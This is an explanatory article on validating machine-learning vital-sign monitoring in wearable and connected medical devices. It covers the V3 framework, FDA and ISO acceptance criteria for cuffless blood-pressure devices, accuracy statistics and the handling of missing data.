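# Validating machine-learning monitoring of vital signs in connected medical devices: data gaps, clinical validity and regulatory review

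## Connected monitors and the three questions of validation

A connected vital-sign monitor measures basic functions of the body and sends the readings over a network to software or a clinician. The vital signs are heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and temperature, and blood oxygen is now commonly included. Engineers call these connected devices, which include smartwatches, rings, adhesive chest patches and hospital bedside monitors, the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT). Many of them also send readings to machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from many labelled examples. The models infer conditions that the sensors do not measure directly, including hypertension (high blood pressure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), sleep apnea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) and sepsis (a life-threatening response to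 infection).

Nurses on ordinary hospital wards usually take a patient's vital signs once every four to eight hours. Breteler, Leigard and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring*, cite studies in which intermittent checks missed more than 80% of episodes of low blood oxygen or low blood pressure. Outside hospital the gaps are longer, and a single clinic reading may be unrepresentative because some people's blood pressure rises when they are nervous. A device that measures all day could fill those gaps, but its readings could also be wrong throughout, so validation has to test whether they are accurate.

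Whether a monitor counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, meaning what the maker says the product is for and for whom. GAO's *Wearable Technologies* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, distinguishes medical devices, which are intended to diagnose or treat disease, from wellness products, which are intended only to support a healthy life. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical wearables before sale and does not review wellness products. A maker can therefore change a product's category by rewriting its description, without changing its hardware or software.

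### From sensor to output

Most of the raw signal comes from four kinds of sensor. *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* (Hughes, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines light into the skin and records how much is reflected or passes through. Each heartbeat changes the volume of blood under the sensor, and therefore the amount of light absorbed, so the trace shows one wave per pulse. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage between points on the skin as the heart beats. A watch takes an ECG from two contacts, one against the wrist and one that the wearer touches with the other hand, while the standard 12-lead ECG in a clinic uses ten electrodes. An accelerometer measures motion along three axes, which software can use to count steps or detect a fall. Many devices measure temperature with a thermistor, a component held against the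 skin whose electrical resistance changes with heat.

The CPC12S, a 90-gram chest sensor from the Bulgarian company Checkpoint Cardio, illustrates how data travel from the body to a server. Breteler and colleagues tested it on 70 hospital patients. Two electrodes on the chest pick up the ECG and breathing movements, a PPG sensor sits on the ear, and a thermistor goes in the armpit. The software does not calculate a vital sign when the signal is too noisy. Otherwise, it produces new values every 20 seconds and sends them by Bluetooth to an Android phone, which uploads them to a secure server.

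Noise is hard to remove. The arm of someone walking briskly swings about once a second, roughly the rate of a heartbeat, so a filter that keeps only plausible pulse frequencies also keeps the arm movement. Designers often use the accelerometer to tell the two apart. After filtering, the software cuts the stream into short windows, which may overlap (for example, 30-second windows starting every 10 seconds), and checks whether each is clean enough to use. Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba (2026), in *From Biosignals to Bedside*, warn that a crude check may discard the stretches a doctor would want to see, because atrial fibrillation makes the pulse irregular and an irregular pulse resembles a corrupted signal.

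Usable windows go to the model, which may run on the watch, on the phone or on a remote server, and which returns a value or a risk score. An alert requires a further rule, for example that the score must stay above a threshold for several windows in a row. Setting a lower threshold and requiring fewer windows catches an episode sooner but produces more false alerts. The designer's choice of these settings affects the product's accuracy as much as the model does.

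### A number, a classification or a forecast

A numerical reading such as "Pulse 72" is straightforward to test in principle, because a more trusted instrument can measure the same quantity at the same moment. This is called the reference measurement, such as an ECG for heart rate or an arterial blood sample for oxygen. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, a 2026 review, reports that the average error of smartwatch heart rates is generally below 10% at rest or at steady effort. Accuracy falls when the wearer changes pace or the watch fits badly.

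An alert for "possible atrial fibrillation" classifies the wearer, so it should be compared with a diagnosis. As Oloko-Oba and colleagues point out, an irregular pulse in a PPG trace is not itself a diagnosis, so good studies of such alerts also have participants wear an ECG recorder. Similarly, a clinician told GAO that a watch ECG might serve as a preliminary sign of atrial fibrillation and prompt a visit, but that a formal diagnosis would rest on a 12-lead ECG.

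A forecast, such as "likely to deteriorate within a day", concerns something that has not happened yet. In November 2025 the Feinstein Institutes, the research arm of the New York hospital network Northwell Health, announced results for a model that analyzed readings from chest patches on 888 inpatients outside intensive care. It flagged patients an average of 17 hours before their condition worsened, and it predicted half of the calls for an emergency team and more than 83% of unplanned transfers to intensive care. The announcement gives no figure for false alarms, which is a large omission. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) describe high false-positive rates as a known weakness of models that forecast deterioration on wards. Forecasts are also hard to score once staff act on them. If a nurse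 responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the record will show an alarm with no event after it, as it would for a false alarm.

### Verification, analytical validation and clinical validation

The phrase "clinically validated" is common in the marketing of digital health products but has no settled meaning. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) set out to define it in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*. They combined the distinction engineers make between verification and validation with the one developers of blood tests make between analytical and clinical validation. The resulting framework, known as V3, has three stages, which *Women’s Health Wearables*, a 2026 review, restates as questions. Does the device capture the signal accurately? Does the algorithm derive the right measure from it? Does that measure mean something about the health of the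 people it is for?

Verification takes place on a laboratory bench, before any person wears the device. To verify an accelerometer, engineers fix the sensor to a table that shakes with a known acceleration and compare the sensor's output with that value, over time and across several units. They set the pass mark in advance. Usually only the manufacturer can do this, because manufacturers often don't share the sensor's raw output.

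Analytical validation tests, in human subjects, whether the algorithm's output matches a reference measurement of the same quantity. For a step counter, the reference is often a person who watches and counts. Goldsack and colleagues use a hip-worn counter to show that a pass may apply only to people like those tested. If its developers built and tested the algorithm on healthy college athletes, it will probably miscount the steps of someone with nerve damage or a gait disorder. The bench result still holds because the sensor is the same, but the algorithm needs a new test in these patients.

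Clinical validation tests whether the output identifies or predicts the intended condition in the intended population. For example, even if a device measures walking speed accurately, only a study of older adults can show whether walking speed predicts dementia in that group.

The CPC12S shows how one device can do well at one point and badly at the next. For a device that reports a number, the error in each reading is the device reading minus the reference reading. The mean error is the average of these differences, and the standard deviation of error measures their spread. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, a range called the limits of agreement.

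For heart rate, the CPC12S had a mean error of 0.0 beats per minute against hospital monitors, with limits of agreement from −6.5 to 7.1. Breteler and colleagues highlight narrower limits, −3.5 to 3.4, from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between patients. They judged the heart rate measurements accurate enough for clinical use, but they had smoothed the data with a 15-minute moving median before the comparison. This removes brief errors that a clinician watching the live feed would see.

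Blood pressure readings at the Utrecht hospital were not accurate enough, even though the mean error was only 1.3 mmHg (millimeters of mercury), well inside the study's limit of 10 mmHg. The limits of agreement ran from −31.9 to 34.6 mmHg, which implies a standard deviation of about 17. A patient whose true mean pressure was 80 could have seen a reading anywhere from 48 to 115. Large errors in both directions had cancelled out in the average, which is why test protocols for blood pressure monitors include criteria for the spread of errors as well as the mean.

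The heart-rate result makes a bad ECG signal an unlikely cause of the blood pressure error, since both calculations use the same ECG. The blood pressure calculation also uses the time a pulse takes to travel from the heart to the ear, which shortens as pressure rises. Some patients were receiving drugs that tighten or relax the blood vessels, which also changes the travel time. Motion noise in the ear signal may have added to the error, and the arterial catheters used as the reference are imperfect too. Still, an earlier prototype had also agreed poorly with an ordinary cuff, so the error more likely comes from the algorithm's method, which can give a wrong answer even when the sensor records its signal properly.

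The heart rate measurement passed analytical validation, but that did not validate it for diagnosis. Breteler and colleagues show one patient's heart rate over four days in intensive care. It rose gradually as pneumonia set in and later jumped when atrial fibrillation began. The device tracked heart rate correctly throughout. A product that claimed to detect pneumonia from heart rate would need its own clinical validation study in patients with and without pneumonia.

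### Measures for a yes-or-no output

Mean error does not apply to an alert, which is either right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 people wear a device that flags a heart condition, and 20 of them have the condition. The prevalence, or share of wearers with the condition, is 2%.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

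Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device flags, here 18 of 20 (90%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag, here 931 of 980 (95%). Both are high, but for a wearer who has just received an alert, the more relevant figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 18 of 67 (27%), so nearly three in four alerts are false.

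PPV depends heavily on prevalence. Give the same device to 1,000 patients at a heart clinic, 200 of whom have the condition, and it will flag 180 of them correctly and 40 others by mistake, for a PPV of 82%. Nothing about the device has changed. (In practice sensitivity and specificity can also shift between groups, because sicker patients may be easier to detect.)

As a rule of thumb, Goldsack and colleagues recommend high sensitivity for screening, where the main worry is a missed case, and high specificity for diagnosis, where the main worry is a false positive. The table gives reason for some caution about the screening advice, because screening usually means testing mostly healthy people, and even a small false-positive rate then produces more false alerts than true ones.

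Two large studies of consumer devices show what it takes to avoid that. As Hughes and colleagues summarize them, the Apple Heart Study followed 419,297 adults, of whom 0.52% received an irregular-rhythm notification, with a PPV of 84% for atrial fibrillation. The Fitbit Heart Study followed 455,699 participants, of whom 1% were notified, with a PPV of 98%. With so few notifications there cannot have been many false ones, and the Apple figures imply a specificity above 99%. But a high PPV does not show how many people with atrial fibrillation were not notified, because a device can achieve a high PPV by alerting only in the most obvious cases.

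Many models produce a score rather than a yes or no. Studies often summarize their performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.0. AUROC covers every possible threshold and ignores prevalence, so it does not measure how many alerts will be false.

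### Usefulness to patients

A monitor can pass all three stages without improving its users' health. V3 covers whether the measurement is sound, and Goldsack and colleagues treat clinical utility, meaning whether using the product improves health or care, as a separate evaluation. *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability* (Bakker, Barge and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth component, usability validation, which tests whether people can operate the device safely and easily, but it still treats clinical utility separately. One of its examples is a blood glucose monitor that the FDA recalled because it could switch its unit of measurement when the user changed the battery. Even if the sensor in such a device is accurate, the patient may misread the number.

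The usual way to find out is a randomized trial that measures patients' outcomes. AMALFI, a British trial that Hughes and colleagues include in their review, enrolled 5,040 people aged 65 or over at moderate to high risk of stroke and offered some of them a 14-day ECG patch. After two and a half years, 26% more people in the patch group than in the usual-care group had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. The estimated stroke rate was 8% higher with the patch, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ranged from 24% lower to 53% higher, so the trial could not establish whether the extra diagnoses had prevented any strokes.

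## Testing a measurement against a reference device

Blood pressure is the hardest of the common vital signs to measure with a wearable sensor. An ordinary monitor inflates a cuff around the arm until it stops the blood flow, then lets the air out and finds the pressures at which the flow returns. It reports the systolic pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) and the diastolic pressure (the low point between beats). A cuffless device records another signal that changes with blood pressure, and an algorithm converts that signal into millimeters of mercury. Analytical validation has to show that this conversion works, but it is easy to design a test that a worthless algorithm would pass.

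### How a cuffless device estimates pressure

Many designs time the pulse. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave along the arteries. Higher pressure stretches the artery walls, stretched walls are stiffer, and a wave travels faster along a stiffer tube. The Moens–Korteweg equation gives the speed:

speed = √(E × h / (2 × r × ρ))

Here E is the stiffness of the artery wall, h its thickness, r the radius of the artery and ρ the density of blood. The device takes a start time from the ECG and an arrival time from a PPG sensor on the finger, wrist or ear. The interval between them, the pulse arrival time, also includes a short delay between the heart's electrical signal and the ejection of blood, which can change while blood pressure stays the same.

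Arterial stiffness, wall thickness and radius differ from person to person, so two people with the same pulse arrival time can have quite different pressures. A watch measures none of these properties, so many makers ask the user to take an ordinary cuff reading at set-up, a step called initialization or calibration. The cuff reading fixes the starting point, but a single reading cannot show how far that user's pulse timing shifts for each mmHg of pressure. The algorithm needs another source for that figure, such as an average from other people. Suppose the algorithm adds 1 mmHg for every millisecond by which the pulse arrives sooner, while the true figure for one user is 1.5 mmHg. The device is exactly right at her set-up pressure, but when her pressure rises by 15 mmHg, her pulse arrives 10 milliseconds sooner and the device shows a rise of only 10 mmHg.

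Other designs use the shape of the PPG wave. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*, a review of 63 sources, describes a shift from single timing measures to models that combine wave shape, ECG timing, motion and posture with facts about the wearer. Age and weight predict blood pressure to some extent, so a model can produce a plausible number from them while using little of the sensor data. That number will not change when the wearer's blood pressure does.

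*FDA drafts guidance on cuffless blood pressure measuring devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists four cuffless devices that the FDA had cleared by 2022. ViSi combines ECG and PPG at the wrist, Caretaker analyzes the pulse wave at the finger, BPro presses a sensor against the artery at the wrist, and Biobeat uses PPG at the wrist or chest. Some newer designs don't need a cuff reading. According to the 2025 review *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitor for Home and Hospital Use*, a device's algorithm determines whether it needs a cuff reading at rest. *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, October 2026) reports the clearance of a ring that tracks pressure continuously without manual calibration.

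### Participants and reference readings

FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), a draft guidance issued in January, is the most detailed public account of what the agency expects. No final version had appeared by early December 2026, and even a final version would not bind manufacturers, who may propose another approach. The draft still matters because the FDA says its recommendations reflect current review practices. It covers only medical devices. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* reports that, under a separate policy, the agency may treat some products that show blood pressure as wellness products.

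For a device meant for adults aged 21 to 50, the FDA recommends at least 85 participants in that age range, with at least 30% women, at least 30% men and at least 25% from each of three bands of skin tone. Each special population in the intended use, such as adults over 50, children, pregnant women, people with irregular heart rhythms or people taking drugs that act on the blood vessels, typically requires at least 85 more participants. A device for adults of any age, including those with irregular rhythms, would therefore need at least 255. At least a fifth of the over-50 group should come from the oldest decade. Machine-learning devices may need even larger samples, but the FDA gives no number.

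These additions are expensive, but there are good reasons for them. Arteries stiffen with age, an irregular rhythm changes the pulse from beat to beat, and vasoactive drugs directly change the pulse's travel time.

The reference depends on how the device reports its results. For a device that takes occasional readings, the reference is manual auscultation, in which a trained observer listens through a stethoscope while the cuff deflates. The FDA points to ISO 81060-2, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard written for automated cuffs. According to *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements*, the 2018 rules require at least 85 people, each with three readings from the new device and four from the reference cuff.

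A continuous device needs a continuous reference, so the FDA recommends using a catheter inside an artery and following a different standard, ISO 81060-3. ISO's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2022), which sets out the standard's scope, gives no fixed cut-off for "continuous", but a device that updates much less often than every 30 seconds does not normally qualify. Doctors rarely put a catheter in the artery of someone who is well, so test subjects tend to be hospital patients lying still. According to BSI's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers*, the standard also offers no method for assessing errors caused by movement. A continuous monitor could therefore meet ISO 81060-3 in an operating room without being tested on anyone who is walking.

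### The static, stability and change tests

The FDA describes three tests, all with the participant seated and at rest unless the intended use requires something else.

The static test checks accuracy soon after set-up. Every cuffless device that reports an actual pressure should take it.

The stability test checks whether that accuracy lasts. It applies to devices that depend on an initial cuff reading or any other stored earlier state. The maker should state on the label how long the calibration holds, and the test should run for that whole period. If the labeled period is 28 days, the FDA suggests a static test on day 1 and stability tests on about day 14 and on day 28. It also suggests varying the time of day where possible, because blood pressure follows a daily rhythm.

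In the change test, investigators deliberately raise and lower participants' blood pressure and check whether the device tracks the changes. Devices should be tested this way if they use an initial reading or stored state, or if they calibrate themselves from personal details such as age or weight. At least 30% of the readings should be large increases and at least 30% large decreases, where large means at least 15 mmHg systolic or 10 mmHg diastolic from the pressure at initialization. Only participants whose pressure changed enough count toward the result. The FDA accepts that natural changes can be closer to everyday use, but they are harder to obtain on schedule, and it asks manufacturers to discuss any plan to use them.

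A device with no calibration of any kind may need only the static test, but that test is much harder for it than for a device calibrated to each person. An uncalibrated algorithm that returned 125 mmHg for everybody would fail, because its errors would be as widely spread as the participants' pressures, perhaps 15 or 20 mmHg. An algorithm that starts from each person's own cuff reading is already close to the correct value.

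### Two limits on error

The FDA takes its acceptance criteria from ISO 81060-2 and applies them separately to each test and population. Criterion 1 requires the mean error across all readings to be within 5 mmHg of zero and the standard deviation of the errors to be below 8 mmHg.

Those limits are fairly loose. If a device's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the most Criterion 1 allows, about 30% of its readings will be off by more than 10 mmHg. An error of that size can make a person with normal blood pressure appear hypertensive.

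Criterion 2 is stricter. The analyst averages each participant's errors and then takes the standard deviation of those averages. The standard's limit on this value falls from 6.95 mmHg when the mean error is zero to about 4.8 mmHg when the mean error is 5 mmHg. These limits are set so that an estimated 85% of errors are no larger than 10 mmHg. A device that reads consistently high is allowed less scatter because its errors are centred closer to that 10 mmHg threshold.

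Researchers often leave out the stricter requirements of the ISO standard. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* observes that studies widely use Criterion 1 to put their errors in context, but many do not meet the standard's other requirements. *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring*, a 2026 review, found studies that met the error limits with fewer than 85 people or too few abnormal pressures. Having too few abnormal pressures is a serious flaw because a model that guesses near the average does well when nearly everyone is near the average. Another 2026 review, *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation*, re-analyzed published results and concluded that a mean error of 5 mmHg and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg do not establish accuracy on their own, even at rest. "Meets the ISO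 limits" in a paper or an advertisement therefore often means only that the device met Criterion 1.

### A device that repeats its first reading

The FDA also recommends judging the three tests separately, without pooling their data. A hypothetical device with no working sensor illustrates why this matters. It only stores the cuff reading from set-up and displays it again, with a random error whose standard deviation is 5 mmHg.

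On day 1 the participants' pressures are still close to their set-up readings. The mean error is 0 and the standard deviation is 5, so the device passes the static test. If resting pressures are the same on days 14 and 28, the device passes both stability tests with the same figures.

In the change test, suppose the true systolic pressure is 15 mmHg above the set-up value for 30% of the readings, 15 mmHg below it for another 30%, and unchanged for the remaining 40%. The display stays at the set-up value, so before any random error it is 15 mmHg too low for the first group and 15 mmHg too high for the second. These errors cancel, so the mean error is 0. The missed changes add 0.6 × 15² = 135 to the mean squared error, and the random error adds 5² = 25, for a total of 160. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 12.6 mmHg, far above the limit of 8 mmHg.

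The four sets of readings are equal in size, so the average squared error of the pooled readings is (25 + 25 + 25 + 160) / 4 = 58.75, and its square root is about 7.7.

| Readings | Mean error (mmHg) | Standard deviation (mmHg) | Criterion 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test, day 1 | 0 | 5.0 | Pass |
| Stability test, day 14 | 0 | 5.0 | Pass |
| Stability test, day 28 | 0 | 5.0 | Pass |
| Change test | 0 | 12.6 | Fail |
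| All four pooled | 0 | 7.7 | Pass |

The pooled result would include more readings than any single test and have an average error of zero, so it would look respectable in a summary. It could also pass criterion 2. If the same people take all four tests, and each person's pressure moves in only one direction, an error of 15 in one of the four tests shifts that person's average by 3.75. The standard deviation of the personal averages is then at most 5.8, below the limit of 6.95.

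The minimum share of large changes matters for the same reason. If only one reading in six had been a large change, the useless device would have passed even the change test, with a standard deviation of 7.9. It fails by a smaller margin on diastolic pressure, where a change of only 10 mmHg counts as large. With the same 30-30-40 split, its diastolic standard deviation is 9.2. Restricting the analysis to readings with a real change would raise that figure to 11.2, and the systolic figure to 15.8.

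The example favors the device by leaving out the day-to-day variation in people's resting pressure. But even if that variation had a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, the stability tests would give a figure of 7.8, and the device would still pass Criterion 1. A stability result is therefore only weak evidence that the sensor contributes anything, though it is good evidence that a calibration has not gone wrong. The change test is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether the sensor contributes.

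### Disagreement over the standards

IEEE 1708, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for wearable cuffless blood pressure devices, has the title that most obviously fits this task. The FDA considers it relevant to every cuffless device but recognizes only part of it, accepting it as a basis for the sample of 85 and rejecting two clauses of the 2014 edition.

The FDA does not believe the measurement method in Clause 4.2.2 gives valid measurements, and tells makers to follow the clinical method in ISO 81060-2 instead. It also sees no statistical justification for the acceptance criteria in Clause 4.5.3.2, and replaces them with the ISO limits.

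The FDA does not explain its statistical objection, but the choice of error measure is probably part of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Wearable Blood Pressure Monitoring in Resource-Limited Settings* reports that IEEE 1708 relies on the mean absolute difference, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. A value of 6 mmHg could come from a device that always reads 6 mmHg too high or from one whose errors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 7.5 mmHg. A correction could fix only the first device. The ISO criteria treat bias and scatter separately.

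IEEE (2026) replaced the disputed edition of its standard with a new one, IEEE 1708-2025, in April, ten weeks after the FDA issued its draft guidance. The FDA's objections refer to clauses of the old edition, so the agency will have to decide how much of the new one to accept before it completes the guidance.

The European Society of Hypertension has its own, broader protocol for cuffless devices. *Beyond the Cuff*, a 2026 review, says the protocol adds checks after a change of position, after exercise and after treatment, and tests whether devices sold as calibration-free give consistent results. ISO is working on a standard for cuffless devices that take intermittent readings. The American Heart Association (2026) cites a committee draft of the standard, numbered 81060-7, in a letter posted in February.

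Cardiologists' advice remains cautious until the standards settle. In *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices*, Parati, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) set out the position of several groups within the European Society of Cardiology. They do not recommend using the devices for clinical decisions, because the evidence of accuracy is insufficient. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, a summary of its December 2025 statement, lists standardized validation and proof of stable calibration among its priorities. This advice is compatible with FDA clearance, which applies to a particular product, use and population, not to cuffless measurement in general.

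### Heart rate, breathing rate and temperature

Other vital signs are easier to test, mainly because the device can measure them from scratch each time. A heart-rate algorithm, for example, counts beats and needs no starting value from another instrument, so it has no stored value to repeat. The reference is usually an ECG.

For breathing rate, the reference can be an observer counting chest movements for a full minute or an instrument tracking the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. Wearables often infer breathing from small changes in an electrical signal across the chest or in the pulse wave, and talking or shifting position can disturb both. A short measurement window adds rounding error, because one breath more or less in 15 seconds changes the calculated rate by four breaths per minute.

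Engineers can easily test a temperature sensor on the bench by placing it in a water bath of known temperature. Testing on the body is harder because skin is usually cooler than the internal organs and its temperature changes with that of the room. A patch may measure skin temperature perfectly and still be a poor guide to fever. If the maker claims that the device reports core temperature, the reference has to be a core measurement, such as one from a rectal or esophageal probe.

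Electronic simulators can test some of these functions without a human subject by feeding a known heartbeat or breathing pattern into the device. This is useful for finding gross faults. But a simulator doesn't reproduce sweat, loose skin or arm movement, and results can be much worse when the device is tested on people.

### A wearable and a bedside monitor compared

In *Validation of wearable vital signs monitoring*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on the mWear, a hospital wearable from the Chinese company Mindray. It has a ring-shaped oxygen sensor, an ECG unit and a small blood pressure unit with an ordinary inflating cuff. The reference was Mindray's own BeneVision N15 bedside monitor.

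The two machines gave identical heart rates and breathing rates on a simulator set to five conditions, including high blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. Their oxygen saturation readings differed slightly. The target for the limits of agreement on oxygen saturation was 3 percentage points either way. Jiang and colleagues report that every measurement stayed within target, but they also report an upper limit of 3.26 for the normal condition.

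Sixteen healthy volunteers aged 21 to 30 wore both systems for two hours in a laboratory at the University of York. Readings every ten minutes gave 13 pairs per person and 208 pairs for each vital sign. The errors below are the wearable's reading minus the bedside monitor's.

| Vital sign | Mean error | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation (percentage points) | −1.0 | 1.5 | −3.9 to 1.8 |
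| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | −4.6 | 7.9 | −20.1 to 10.9 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | −0.5 | 6.8 | −13.8 to 12.8 |
| Heart rate from ECG (beats per minute) | −0.2 | 5.6 | −11.1 to 10.7 |
| Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | 1.4 | 4.8 | −7.9 to 10.8 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agreement was strong, and they emphasize that between 92% and 95% of the differences fell within the limits of agreement. But the limits are calculated from those same differences, so about 95% will fall inside them for nearly any device, whether or not it is accurate. The device should be judged by how wide the limits are and whether a clinician could tolerate errors of that size.

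By that measure the results are mixed. The breathing-rate limits mean that when the bedside monitor showed a volunteer breathing at a normal 16 breaths per minute, the wearable could have shown anything from 8 to 27. British hospitals use an early-warning score that gives its highest mark for breathing to rates of 8 or below and 25 or above, so an error at either extreme could call a doctor to a healthy person. The heart-rate limits were more than five times as wide as the team's simulator target of 2 beats per minute. The systolic pressure readings narrowly met both parts of Criterion 1, but they came from 16 people rather than 85.

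Some of the disagreement may come from how the devices were compared rather than from the wearable. Two monitors that average over different numbers of seconds will give different readings whenever the heart rate changes, and two cuffs cannot easily measure the same arm at once. Using two products from one manufacturer could also hide errors, because they may share software and any mistake common to both would cancel out. A manual count of breaths, or a reference device from another manufacturer, would have helped to separate these explanations.

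The 208 pairs also carry less information than 208 independent pairs would, because 13 readings from one person resemble each other more than readings from 13 people. The volunteers had to stay beside the bedside monitor for the full two hours, so the study could not test the wearable on people moving around, which is the main use of a wearable. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, the small sample and the absence of patients. They also removed signal dropouts and movement errors before the analysis, so the table shows the wearable's accuracy only for the remaining readings.

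## Gaps in the stream of readings

The mWear comparison left out signal dropouts, as accuracy studies often do, but in daily life dropouts can make up half the record. In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) examined 1.6 million days of data from smartwatches and fitness trackers and found that none was complete. On average, 49% of a day's readings were missing, even though the team had already excluded days with more than 80% missing.

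Missing data here means readings that the device should have recorded but did not, or recorded too poorly to use. Information that its sensors cannot supply, such as a blood test result, is a separate problem.

### Why readings go missing

Some gaps result from how people charge and wear their devices. As of 2023, most Fitbits needed one or two hours of charging at least once a week, and people sometimes forgot to put them back on, according to *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*. A loose strap also causes gaps, because an optical sensor needs contact with the skin.

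Other gaps come from the device. It may switch off a sensor in certain modes, and its software deletes impossible values, such as a heart rate of zero. Measures that share a sensor tend to disappear together, though some are lost more easily than others. In Garmin data from one person with epilepsy, *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data* (2026) found that the time between beats was missing whenever the heart rate was. Blood oxygen needs a cleaner signal, and when it was missing, heart rate was also missing only about 30% of the time.

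Data can also be lost after a good measurement. *Mitigating data quality challenges in ambulatory wrist-worn wearable monitoring* describes a wristband that did not reconnect automatically after losing its Bluetooth link, so the user had to restart it. Software faults can also cause large gaps. In a study of children with heart disease, *The Validation and Accuracy of Wearable Heart Rate Trackers in Children*, the wearable lost an average of 2.5% of its data. For the last nine participants, a bug cut night-time sampling from once a second to once a minute, and 36% to 40% of their data went missing.

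Data loss varies widely between products. Bladon, Ainsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis*, let people with psychosis choose one of three devices and counted the days with any heart-rate data. The median was 80.1% of days for the Fitbit, 49.3% for the Apple Watch and 31.2% for the Samsung watch. Because participants chose their own devices, some of the difference may reflect differences between the wearers. But the Samsung watch also needed the most troubleshooting for data-flow faults, and the researchers stopped using it.

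Some devices take a reading only when the user starts one. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, patients who had undergone a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation sent watch ECGs on 35.8% of days. The study estimated each patient's burden as the share of monitored days with a positive ECG, which gives two minutes of atrial fibrillation the same weight as a whole day. One patient with a burden of 9.6% over the year spent only 0.12% of a 24-hour continuous recording in atrial fibrillation. Another had a burden of 1.4% but was in atrial fibrillation for the entire recording. The figures need not match because they cover different periods, but the watch estimate gives little information about how long episodes last.

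Researchers have no agreed minimum for a usable record. The Fitbit paper cites a common definition in which a valid day has at least ten hours of data and a valid week has at least three valid days. A week with data for 30 of its 168 hours, or 18%, would pass. A stricter rule excludes more people. *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* required 70% of the expected data and excluded 15 of its 31 participants.

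### Three types of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a reading more or less likely to be missing. *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* (Mobley, Gittner and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap does not depend on the wearer or the readings, as when a Bluetooth link fails at random. The remaining readings are then a smaller but representative sample.

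Data are *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends only on things the study recorded. Mobley and colleagues gave Garmin watches to 300 young women in informal settlements in Kampala for five nights. Of 1,495 nights, 455 (30%) had no sleep data. The share rose from 22% on the first night to 47% on the fifth, largely because batteries ran down. If the night number fully explains the gaps, an analyst can use the recorded fifth nights to estimate the missing ones.

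Data are *missing not at random* when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, or on something nobody recorded. For example, a patient may take off a watch because her symptoms are severe. *Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (2025) found signs of this in young cancer patients, whose wearing habits appeared to be linked to their activity. Someone who wears a tracker mainly while exercising will look more active than she is.

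No test on the recorded data alone can rule out the third type, because that would require the lost values. Mobley and colleagues first used Little's test, which compares average values between groups with different patterns of gaps, and rejected the "completely at random" explanation. They then tried to predict the gaps from recorded facts such as the night number and whether the woman had a job. One model reached an AUROC of 0.70, which they took as support for "missing at random". This result shows that recorded facts explain some of the gaps, but unrecorded ones could explain others. Of the 37 watches with no sleep data, 28 had recorded both heart rate and activity, and the researchers suspect that some women took them off at night. If poor sleepers did so more often, bad nights would be overrepresented among the missing data.

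Gap lengths are another clue to why readings are missing. If every reading had the same independent chance of being lost, longer gaps would become rarer at a constant rate. Heart-rate gaps in people with type 2 diabetes did not follow that pattern, and *Missing Data Statistics Provide Causal Insights into Data Loss* classified them as missing not at random. That classification goes too far, because an hour on the charger also produces a long gap, whatever the wearer's heart rate would have been.

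### When the illness causes the gap

Watch ECGs show why the third type is dangerous. Their algorithms do not classify a recording when the heart rate is outside set limits. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, a meta-analysis, gives upper limits of 150 beats per minute for the Apple Watch, 120 for the Samsung Galaxy Watch and 100 for the Withings ScanWatch. Across the studies it pooled, 15% of results were inconclusive. Atrial fibrillation often makes the heart race, which can push the heart rate above the limit and prevent the watch from detecting the condition.

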